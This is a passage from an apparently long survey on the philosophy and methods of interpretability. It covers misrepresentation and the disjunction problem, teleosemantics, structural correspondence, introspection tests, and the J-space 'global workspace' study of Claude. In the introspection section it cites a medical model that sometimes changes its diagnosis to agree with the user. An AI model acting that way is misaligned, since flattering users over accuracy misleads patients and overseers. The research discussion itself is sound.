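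The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since adding an "or" to the content can turn any mistake into a correct response. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a related difficulty that Fodor raised. A brain state caused by a dog also correlates with the light the dog reflects and with the image on the retina, so correlation gives no reason to say that the state stands for the dog rather than the light or the image.

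In a forum dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen argue that people who interpret neural networks have the same problem and mostly don't deal with it. Suppose horses activate a direction in an image network, and a cow photographed at night sometimes does too. A researcher looking for a direction that is active only when there is a horse will reject this one or conclude that it has several meanings, when it may be a horse detector that makes mistakes.

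Scoring descriptions by how well they predict activity can make this worse. Suppose the direction is active on 80 pictures of horses and 20 pictures of cows at night, and on nothing else. The description "horse" covers 80 per cent of the active cases and has a balanced accuracy of 0.90, while "horse or cow at night" has a balanced accuracy of 1. A researcher who keeps the higher-scoring description will no longer count the direction's activity on the 20 cow pictures as a mistake.

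### Function as a standard

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, according to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, because hearts helped our ancestors survive by pumping and not by thumping. A heart that stops still has this function, which is why we can say it has gone wrong. Millikan and others use the same idea to explain what a state stands for, an approach called teleosemantics. On this view, a state stands for horses if its function is to indicate horses, and misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

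Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A frog snaps at small black flying things. The habit persisted because these were usually flies, which fed the frog, so the frog fails if it catches a black pellet. Harding notes that philosophers disagree about which part of the frog matters most, with Karen Neander emphasising the system that produces a state and Millikan the system that uses it. On Neander's view, the frog's state may stand for "small, dark, moving thing", which its eyes can detect, and on Millikan's, "food", which its stomach needs.

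A neural network has no ancestors in this sense, but Shea's version of the theory can still apply to it. He bases content on task functions, which are outcomes that a system reliably produces and that some process has stabilised. The process can be evolution, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. Landau and Keren explain his response to Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's theory its states have no content. Shea agrees that they have none when the copy is created, but thinks they acquire content as it learns from feedback.

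If content depends on history, a network whose random initial weights happened to equal those of a trained network would have states without content. Every probe and intervention would still give the same results on both networks, so no experiment on a network's states can test whether content depends on history.

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) treat this as a reason to reject the theory. They argue that a system's past is outside the system and can't affect what it does now, and that only an outside observer can know about it. They instead require that the system itself be able to discover the error. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake, for example, expects it to move or bite and can notice that it doesn't. By this standard, a simple image classifier that labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old" has made no mistake from its own perspective,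 because it responds to wrinkles and the wrinkles are there. They also simulated a small network that can discover errors. If its "salt" unit is active during tasting but nothing tastes salty, an error unit activates and suppresses the "salt" unit.

A reader of the dialogue similarly suggested that the response to the cow is mistaken if it leads to false predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If the network predicts brown fur and black-and-white patches with equal probability, the state may mean exactly "horse or cow at night". A researcher could test this by giving an image generator the dark picture and having it produce a brighter version.

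Wentworth and Petersen recommend finding out what training has optimised a state to do, although Wentworth isn't sure that this is the right approach. Other readers raised several problems with it:

- If the training data contained no cows at night, training neither encouraged nor discouraged the response to them.
- Training rewards the output of the whole network. A network could recognise horses perfectly using units that each respond to a strange mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, if later layers combine them well.
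- The mistake may be in the measurement. A sparse autoencoder's "cat" unit might respond to raccoons even if the network's own cat detector doesn't.

Researchers with access to the training data can at least check whether the first problem arises, which a biologist studying frogs can't do. The second problem is more serious because it means a single state may have no function of its own.

### What training rewards in a language model

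Language models go through several stages that could give their states a function. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token more probable. Many developers then fine-tune the model with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further changes to the weights. Finally, a user writes a prompt, which changes the model's internal states but not its weights.

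Williams argues that these stages set different standards of success. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, that hardly anyone has heard about it yet, and that a model still answers "Warsaw":

| Stage | What it rewards | Is "Warsaw" still a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probable text | Yes, because most people still write "Warsaw" |
| Fine-tuning with human feedback | Answers that people rate as helpful and honest | No, if the model's task is now to give true answers |
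| Prompting | Nothing, because the weights stay the same | It depends on how one defines the task |

Pretraining doesn't reward an answer for being true. Fine-tuning can, because the raters respond to what the answers mean, but only as far as the raters know the truth. If they hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would reward "Warsaw", and it wouldn't be obvious whether they had taught the model to be right or to agree with them.

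Harding leaves open whether learning from examples in a prompt can establish a function. She also mentions that developers abandon unsuccessful models, which is a form of selection. In her own solution, the researcher specifies the task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Williams prefers to derive the task from the model's history, so that content doesn't depend on a researcher's choice. Harding's approach is easier to apply and suits a prompted task that nobody trained the model to do. However, two researchers who specify different tasks can reach different conclusions about the same state.

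A model can give a false answer even when its state is correct. Williams suggests that if a prompt calls for text by someone who is bad at geography, a model might first represent the real capital and then move from it to a likely mistake. Researchers have to test the states themselves to find out where an error arises.

### Correcting a state

Harding's third criterion for representation is that a state can misrepresent, and she proposes a test for individual mistakes. Suppose someone has fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suspects that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the state so that it indicates a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

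Harding again uses a set of successful probes as stand-ins for the later layers. The intervention $a$ has to bring the prediction of every probe $g$ closer to the true answer $p$:

$$D_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,g(a(h))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p\,\|\,g(h)\big)$$

It must also meet the control condition by leaving other information nearly unchanged. "Waltzes" is certainly a noun here, so the divergence is $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe gives to "noun". If this probability rises from 20 to 70 per cent, the divergence falls from 2.32 to 0.51 bits. The state misrepresents the word if BERT then gives "grammatical" a higher probability than before.

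Harding distinguishes a wrong representation from no representation. If BERT's states carried no information about parts of speech, the state for "waltzes" couldn't be wrong about them. A single state can be wrong only because it belongs to a set of states that distinguish nouns from verbs. If one plausible probe classifies the state as "noun" and another as "verb", then on her account the later layers have no definite interpretation of it.

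To approximate the intervention, researchers can calculate how a small change in each number of the state would affect a probe's loss, then adjust the state in small steps that lower the loss. Harding notes that existing versions of this method usually rely on a single probe. The adjusted state may also just push BERT towards the answer "grammatical". A researcher could check this by making the same change while BERT processes "John danced waltzes the across room", which is still ungrammatical when "waltzes" is a noun. If BERT labels that sentence as grammatical too, the first result is little evidence about nouns and verbs.

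Harding's test identifies mistakes by their effect on the output, so it misses mistakes that improve the output. In the earlier two-unit network, unit A is usually 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. Suppose the network's output reverses A. If A is 0 for a plural subject, correcting it to 1 makes the output worse. By Harding's test, A doesn't misrepresent this subject, even though 0 is its usual value for singular subjects.

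### Whether a definition needs error

Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his criteria. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He considers these conditions jointly sufficient but doesn't claim that each is necessary.

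Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that success also depends on how the system uses the state. Someone who holds the Toronto map the wrong way round can get lost even if the map is correct. Conversely, a driver who stays on the highways can do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways.

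This is a good argument against Harding's test, and the network that reverses unit A is a similar case. It is a weaker argument against requiring that a representation can be wrong, because to call the second map mostly inaccurate, Yetman has to assume that it stands for the streets of Toronto and misrepresents them. He also points out that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue. But a belief that amounts to knowledge would have been false if the world had been different, and Harding only requires that error be possible in principle.

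Yetman's conditions also seem to leave the disjunction problem unsolved. If a network outputs "horse" both for horses and for cows at night, its behaviour is as robustly related to "horse or cow at night" as it is to "horse". The conditions do exclude some irrelevant contents. For example, a map carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent them, because nobody who navigates with the map does anything related to ink.

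In a footnote to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests another role for error. He thinks information and use help determine what a state stands for, whereas the possibility of misrepresentation is a condition that any adequate theory of content should meet. On this view, a researcher has to check that her definition allows for misrepresentation, but she doesn't have to observe an error in each state before calling it a representation. A definition based only on information fails this check.

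### Representing by resemblance

A map represents streets because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. It doesn't respond to streets as a detector responds to faces. Some philosophers think internal states can represent in the same way as a map, through a structural correspondence. This correspondence pairs states with items in the world so that the relations among the states preserve the pattern of relations among the items. The relations among the states can differ in kind from those among the items. In the rat's hippocampus, for example, each place cell is most active at one location, and cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections, so connection strength corresponds to nearness in space.

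The idea of comparing patterns of similarity comes from psychology. In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman had people judge how similar the shapes of US states were, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines, and found that the two sets of judgments largely agreed. In 2008, the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini developed this idea into representational similarity analysis, a method for comparing brains, models and behaviour.

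Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer with two units represents colours. She records the states for three colours, which are (0, 0) for red, (0, 3) for orange and (4, 3) for blue, and calculates the distance between each pair. She also has people rate how different the colours look, from 0 to 10:

| Pair | Difference according to people | Distance between states |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 3 |
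| Orange and blue | 8 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 9 | 5 |

She then compares the two columns. Both put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. If the distances had been 3, 5 and 4, the correlation would have been 0.5. She does not have to match a unit in the layer to anything in the brain or in the colours, so she can use the same method for systems of very different sizes.

Three items are far too few for a real study, because random states would give the right order one time in six. With 50 colours there would be 1,225 pairs to compare. But even a perfect match wouldn't show what the states stand for. Three towns that are 3, 4 and 5 miles apart have the same pattern of distances, and the layer presumably doesn't represent those towns. Williams imagines that the states of a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, a match that would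 explain nothing about the frog.

Most philosophers who favour this approach therefore require that the system exploit the correspondence. Following Shea, Williams divides this into two conditions: later processing must depend on the relations between the states, and the system's success must depend on how well these relations match the domain. The asteroids fail the second condition. If a person's neurons differed slightly in colour, the differences might match something in the world, but they would fail the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to them.

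Structural correspondence makes it easy to say what an error is. A map with one town in the wrong place is wrong about that town, though it still matches the others. But we can call this an error only if we know which area the map is meant to show, and the approach needs some account of function or use to settle that.

### Colours and capitals in language models

Models that process only text never see a colour or visit a city. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can learn the form of language but not its meaning. They compared it to an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable and learns to imitate the messages without having seen the objects they mention. Structural correspondence offers a possible reply, because a system's internal states could match the structure of things it has never encountered.

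Williams cites a 2021 study that found such a match. Abdou and colleagues compared the similarities between colours with the similarities between the states that BERT and two other models produced for colour words. The match was modest but statistically significant. However, people probably use the words for similar colours in similar sentences. The models might rely only on these patterns of word use, and the match with the colours themselves would then be a side effect.

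Some evidence suggests that models use relations between states. Merullo and colleagues found in 2024 that language models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to the internal state. When the researchers took the vector from a question about Poland and added it to the state for China, the answer became "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

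Chen and colleagues came closer to testing whether success depends on the match in 2023. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the states of two models. Pushing the states away from the correct coordinates made the models much worse at naming the country a city was in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that the models had only been pretrained, so by his standard the researchers should have scored them on how probable their answers were, not on whether they were true. He adds that the study didn't test whether the models relied on word statistics instead of geography.

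Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits a correspondence with the world or only with patterns of words that occur together. Texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja, so the pattern of real capitals differs from the pattern of word co-occurrence. A researcher could alter a layer to match one pattern more closely, then do the same for the other. If a closer match with the real capitals improves performance more, the model exploits a correspondence with the world. This could be true even of a pretrained model, because knowing the facts is one way to predict what people write. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown that they do.

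### The platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers also use patterns of similarity to compare models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues did this with kernel alignment, which measures whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Larger and more capable models were more alike, even when they had different architectures or processed different kinds of data. To explain this, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

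Landau and Keren object that alignment between models doesn't show what they represent. Two people with copies of the same faulty map agree about where everything is, but both are wrong. High alignment could mean only that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. Landau and Keren accept a modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models approach a shared statistical model of what produces their data. They object to inferring from this that the models represent the structure of reality.

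Some of the alignment may also be due to chance. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared. The remaining alignment was more local, and they call their interpretation of it "Aristotelian". Studies of alignment therefore need a chance baseline that accounts for model size, just as studies of sparse autoencoders need random networks for comparison. Even alignment well above this baseline would not show what the states represent, so Landau and Keren recommend studying what the states do in particular tasks.

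### Concepts, beliefs and goals

Most of these tests look for single concepts, such as "horse" or "noun". Chalmers argues that this isn't enough to understand what an AI system is doing. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the complete proposition isn't enough, because a system that represents "members of this group often fail to get loans" might hold it as a belief about the world or as a goal.

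Chalmers calls beliefs, goals and similar states propositional attitudes, and wants researchers to develop ways of recording them as a system runs. The difference between beliefs and goals matters for defining error, because a belief is wrong if the world doesn't match it, but a goal isn't wrong just because nobody has achieved it yet. Harding's test moves a state towards the truth, so it makes sense for beliefs but not for goals.

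Existing methods can find some simple beliefs. Chalmers describes a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Probes could detect from its states whether a given square held a black piece, and when researchers changed the state to indicate a white piece, the network chose moves that fit the change. But using a separate probe for each proposition can't reveal propositions that nobody thought of in advance.

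### What an experiment could decide

Experiments can show whether correcting a state improves the output, whether a model relies on real capitals or on word statistics, and whether two models are more alike than chance would explain. But they can't always establish what counts as a mistake, even if everyone knows how the system works and how it came about.

Baker and colleagues mention animals that gain from detecting predators too readily. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit of energy when it responds to a false alarm and 100 units when it misses a predator. It is then better off fleeing whenever the probability of a predator is more than about 1 per cent. If the probability is 2 per cent, it should flee, although there will be no predator in 98 out of 100 such cases. The state that makes it flee might stand for "predator" and be wrong in those 98 cases, or it might stand for "possible predator"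 and be right in all 100.

One reader of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue proposed training small networks with similar incentives, so that researchers would know in advance that the networks contained imperfect detectors. This would be a good test of whether a method can locate such detectors. But researchers who agreed on every weight and training example could still disagree about whether a detector's false alarms were errors. Someone using the detector to count predators has to treat them as errors, but a biologist explaining why the animal survives has no reason to, because the false alarms are part of the explanation.

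## Borrowing concepts from psychology

Psychologists study how people explain, understand and report things, and interpretability researchers borrow from this work in two ways. Some use findings about human explanation to decide what an explanation of a model should contain. Others apply words for human abilities, such as "introspection", to models. Both can lead to better tests. But an explanation that suits people can still be wrong about the model, and a word for a human ability can lead readers to assume the model has abilities no one has tested for.

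### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things, because he thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations. A year earlier, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, had checked 17 papers from a workshop's reading list and found only one whose method came from research on human explanation. They warned that the experts who build models are poor judges of what helps lay users.

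One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if she wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since that would have cooled him too. A researcher who scores explanations therefore has to specify the comparison first. Suppose a loan model adds up points, and a rejected applicant asks why it approved her colleague and not her. Her score is 60 points lower than his, 40 of them because of her payment history and 20 because of her postcode. An explanation that cites her debts may be accurate, but it doesn't answer her question, because her colleague has the same debts.

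People also rarely want every cause of an event, and usually settle for one or two. According to the studies that Miller and colleagues cite, people tend to pick causes that are unusual, controllable or close to the event. A short explanation may therefore be more useful than a complete one, so completeness alone is a poor score. In the loan example, a letter that mentions only payment history covers 40 of the 60 points, or 67 per cent of the difference. As in Nofshin and colleagues' loan example, that may be enough for the applicant but not for an employee looking for discrimination, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. A researcher should report what an explanation leaves out as well as how much it covers.

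Miller also found that causes matter more to people than probabilities. "Most applicants like you don't get a loan" is unsatisfying, even if true, unless something explains the pattern. "You missed three payments" is much more satisfying. People rating explanations in a test may therefore prefer causal wording whether or not the causal claim is correct. The researcher has to check the claim separately, by rerunning the model without the missed payments. Ratings also favour simple explanations, as Gilpin and colleagues warned, even over more probable ones.

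Miller's remaining finding, that explanations are social, concerns how people adapt them to a listener.

### Satisfying explanations and true ones

These findings all describe the explanations people give and accept. Miller and colleagues suggest that if trust is the main goal, simpler explanations may help establish it. They also report that people don't judge an explanation mainly by how likely its cause is to be true. A developer who follows this research closely could produce explanations that people readily accept even when the model is wrong.

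People are also poor judges of whether they have understood something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. The illusion was weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and absent for procedures. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people who can see a device's parts may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together.

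A loan officer who sees a model's rules on her screen may make the same mistake. If a researcher asks her only whether she understands the model, her answer may measure the illusion. It would be better to have her predict the model's outputs (forward simulation) and explain each prediction before she rates her understanding again. Her second rating will probably be more realistic, but her predictions are more direct evidence of how well she understands the model.

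A person can fully understand an explanation that is false. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued that researchers should evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately and shouldn't use human judgments to measure faithfulness. People who don't know how a model works can't tell whether an explanation describes it correctly.

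Suppose a bank tests two letters on the same 100 rejected applications. It asks readers whether each letter is convincing, then changes the input that the letter names and reruns the model:

| Reason in the letter | Readers who find it convincing | Decisions that change with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Your debts | 90% | 3% |
| Your postcode | 35% | 70% |

The first letter is plausible but mostly unfaithful, and the second is the reverse. A bank that relied on a forced choice between the letters would send the wrong one. But rerunning the model is a rough test of faithfulness, because it can miss an input that matters only in combination with another and doesn't check the steps between input and output.

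*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) mentions a possible defence of plausible explanations: we accept other people's accounts of their decisions without being able to check them. This is true, but those accounts are often wrong. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, volunteers chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. We can live with this partly because we know a lot about people from other sources, whereas we know much less about models.

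### Introspection

Applying mental words to models can also presuppose the understanding or agency in dispute. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even experts describe AI systems this way. They compare this to seeing faces in clouds, and coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text. They don't conclude that every mental description of a model is mistaken, but each one needs its own evidence.

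In psychology, introspection is a person's observation of her own thoughts and feelings. It interests psychologists because she seems to have access to these thoughts and feelings that nobody else has. She can know that she is thinking of Paris without watching her own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it or ask her.

Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, turns this into a definition for language models with three requirements:

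- **Self-consistency:** the model's descriptions of itself match its behaviour or its internal workings.
- **Causality:** if training changes the behaviour, the descriptions change too, and the other way round.
- **Privileged access:** the model describes itself better than another model can, when both have the same resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs.

Li gives the example of a medical model that sometimes changes its diagnosis to agree with the user. Suppose this happens in 30 of 100 cases, and the researcher asks the model in each case whether the user's opinion affected the diagnosis. If the model always answers "no", it is right 70 times. If it is right 85 times, its answers seem to reflect some self-knowledge. But if a second model, trained on the same examples, answers correctly about the first model 84 times, the first has hardly any privileged access. The second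 model serves as a baseline, like the untrained networks in probing tests.

The results so far are mixed. Li reports that models trained to explain their own computations did so better than other models could, for three types of explanation and especially when training examples were scarce. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models without such training. They compared the models' answers to questions about grammar and word prediction with the probabilities the models gave to sentences and words. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a very similar model's, so the study found no evidence of privileged access. The two results are compatible if privileged access requires special training or exists only for some properties.

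Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a more direct test on Anthropic's model Claude. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its internal states, and while it read the question, they added a direction associated with a word such as "lightning" to those states. In most trials, Claude named the right word. This result is impressive but may show less than it seems to. The experiment grew out of a run in which the researchers started Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. Claude's most likely next word was "elephant", which was already active in its internal states although nobody had implanted it. An answer that starts with such a claim can therefore show that Claude is able to name an active concept, but not that it can tell whether someone implanted it.

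In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), an invited response to Gurnee and colleagues' study, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that human introspection is real but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. They suspect that language models have a similar limit, because earlier research at Anthropic found that a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

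Li's definition leaves out awareness, which many people consider the essence of introspection. It also counts any process that gives more accurate self-descriptions than an outsider's, even if the model observes nothing. Li openly chooses a notion that suits interpretability rather than a general one. However, Li also argues that introspective methods are "by definition" better than methods that use an outside model. That follows from the definition, but it can't show that any particular model is introspective.

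### The global workspace

In 1988, the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. We become aware of something when it enters a "global workspace", which holds little information at a time and makes it available to all the processors. The theory is meant to explain why people can talk about, reason with and deliberately hold in mind only a small part of what their brains process. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version, which predicts a measurable event called ignition: when a stimulus is just strong enough to notice, brain activity jumps over a wide area about a quarter of a second later, instead of growing gradually.

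Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Claude. They first searched for directions in its internal states that dispose it to produce particular words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in a state would affect the model's final internal states at the same and later positions, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. Leaving out a normalising step, the scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary are

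$$\text{scores} = W_U\, J_\ell\, h$$

where $h$ is the state and $W_U$ is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for each token. The averaging is meant to separate words that a state generally disposes the model to produce from words it leads to in a single context. Each token gets its own direction, and the researchers call combinations of a few of these directions, typically up to 25, the "J-space". It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the states.

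They then tested five properties that psychologists associate with conscious access. Most of the tests swapped two directions. A state that contains a lot of "spider" and little "ant" contains a lot of "ant" and little "spider" after the swap, and everything else stays the same.

| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Claude thinks of a sport, and researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | Across categories, 88% of new items reached the five likeliest answers |
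| Deliberate control | Claude has to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" became the top word; without such instructions, target words almost never appeared |
| Internal reasoning | "Spider" becomes "ant" in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs | The answer changed from 8 to 6; 70% of swaps in 50 such questions succeeded |
| Flexible use | "France" becomes "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 at double strength |
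| Selectivity | "Spanish" becomes "French" in questions about a Spanish text | Claude named a French author, but still continued the text in Spanish |

The result for report partly follows from the method, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so a control experiment is more informative. They split each concept's usual pattern of activity into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then scaled both to the same strength and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. For unspoken steps in reasoning, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant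 J-space activity fixed.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. They also don't claim that it has separate processors that compete to enter a workspace, or loops like those that keep information active in the brain. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an essay that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the work shows neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience. But Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, opens by asking them to consider which parts of their own brain activity they can access, so some will probably take the comparison further than the researchers do.

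Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark, but list several differences from the brain. The original draft didn't show ignition, and 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. After they raised these points, Anthropic ran further analyses and found that later layers quickly settled on one interpretation when the evidence was ambiguous, and that the 25 concepts seemed to form about six coherent ideas. Dehaene and Naccache say ignition is still "to be fully demonstrated". Their comments carry weight because they developed the theory and know it well, but they also have an interest in its success.

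In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of Claude's internal states are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these states form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms for entering it and for affecting the rest of the network. The strongest is that the stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes. They think the evidence strongly supports the weakest claim but is inconclusive about whether the states form a unified stream. For instance, states useful for arithmetic and states useful for fiction might affect the output through unrelated mechanisms. The J-space would still contain both, because the method selects directions with large effects on future words, whatever mechanism produces those effects. The method also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

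### A procedure for importing a term

Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, argue that AI researchers usually understand rigour as the correct use of methods. They add five other kinds, including conceptual rigour, which requires researchers to state their constructs clearly and justify them. For a term from psychology, the two cases suggest four steps:

1. State what the term explains in its original field.
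2. Keep the part that an experiment on a model can test, and specify the experiment.
3. Name what you have dropped.
4. State which result would make you withdraw the term.

A paper that borrows a concept but drops part of its meaning should name that part, because readers may still assume it. For Dehaene and Naccache, entering the workspace is the same thing as becoming conscious of something, so a machine with a real global workspace would be conscious to some degree. Someone who shares their theory can't accept "Claude has a global workspace" and treat consciousness as a separate question, as Gurnee and colleagues do.

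Researchers leave the last step vague more often than the others. It is easy for introspection, because under Li's definition, a model isn't introspective in a given respect if an outside model with equal resources describes it just as well. The step is harder for the workspace, because a failed swap can't count against the theory if researchers can always blame the method. For example, swaps of number words often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace or that the method may have found the wrong directions for them.

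Selectivity has a similar problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that researchers could define an automatic task as one that doesn't depend on the J-space. By definition, no automatic task could then need the J-space, so the claim of selectivity would be untestable. It would be better for psychologists to classify the tasks before anyone runs the swaps. If swaps then disrupted the automatic tasks as often as the flexible ones, the researchers should withdraw the claim that the J-space is selective. They would also lose much of the case for calling it a workspace.

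### Coining new words instead

Hewitt and colleagues would avoid much of this by giving machine concepts new names, because they assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. When researchers at OpenAI found a unit in 2017 that tracked whether reviews were positive, they called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write something like "sentiment$_M$", to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has examined. They also cite a 2023 study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, which suggests that people can learn at least some machine concepts.

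To create a new word, they add a token to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that belong to that token. The training data consist of prompts with the new word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. They tried this on Google's Gemma model with three words:

- A replacement for "ensure" taught Gemma to respect length limits. The original model never produced answers of the requested 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, but with the new word many more answers were long enough.
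- A word for variety helped when Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Normally it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number. The new word raised this chance considerably.
- A word for what Gemma itself considers "good" came from answers it had scored highly. On a five-point scale, Gemma gave an average of 3.8 to "extremely good" answers in this sense and 3.2 to "extremely not good" ones.

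The first two words convey human concepts to the machine, and the results mainly show that training on examples works better than an ordinary request. Only the third is meant to teach people about a machine's concept. It showed that Gemma gives high scores to effusive answers and low scores to refusals. But the researchers could report this in ordinary English, which weakens the case that understanding needs new words. They reply that descriptions can replace a word but are long and hard to combine, just as it would be cumbersome to describe a house each time instead of saying "house". They also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

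A coined term such as "J-space" also has a drawback, because it has no history of research from which to draw experiments. The borrowed term "global workspace" led Dehaene and Naccache to propose tests that neuroscientists already use on people. One comes from research on conditioning, where people and animals seem to need awareness to link two events separated by a gap in time. In the equivalent test for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

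Gurnee and colleagues in effect use both approaches. They coin "J-space" for what they measured and borrow "global workspace" to claim what it resembles. If later experiments rule out ignition or a unified stream, researchers can drop the comparison without renaming the measurements.

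## Borrowing concepts from sociology

When a loan officer reads an explanation of a model's decision, a psychologist might study her thinking. A sociologist would add that she learned her categories from other people, reads the explanation in a particular workplace, and will probably have to justify her decision to a colleague or an applicant. On this view, interpretability is a property of the relation between a model, its readers and their setting, so examining the model alone cannot establish whether it is interpretable.

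### How sociologists measure interpretation

Sociologists have had as much trouble defining "meaning" as computer scientists have had defining "interpretability". *The Sociology of Interpretation* (Goldberg and Singell, 2024) suggests treating meaning as a person's interpretation of a stimulus, which can be an object, an action or a symbol. It divides interpretation into categorisation (what is this?) and association (what is it like?). During the Covid-19 pandemic, an American who saw someone in a face mask might have categorised the person as sick or as a liberal. Two people who both thought "liberal" could still associate the word with different things, one with compassion and the other with political correctness.

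Interpretations differ from attitudes, since people can share an attitude toward something they interpret differently. Two people may both dislike sitting next to someone in a mask, one because she thinks the person is ill and the other because she thinks the person is a liberal. Two rejected applicants may both call a bank's letter unfair, although one read "irregular account activity" as an accusation of fraud and the other as a reference to missed payments. If the bank only asks how fair the letter seems, it will miss this difference.

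Goldberg and Singell's formulas for shared interpretation suggest a way to find out:

1. Ask a few readers what "irregular account activity" means, and turn their answers into a list of categories.
2. Show each reader several letters that give this reason, and have her choose a category each time.
3. Use the share of times that reader $i$ chooses category $c$ as an estimate of the probability $P_i(c \mid s)$, where $s$ is the stimulus.
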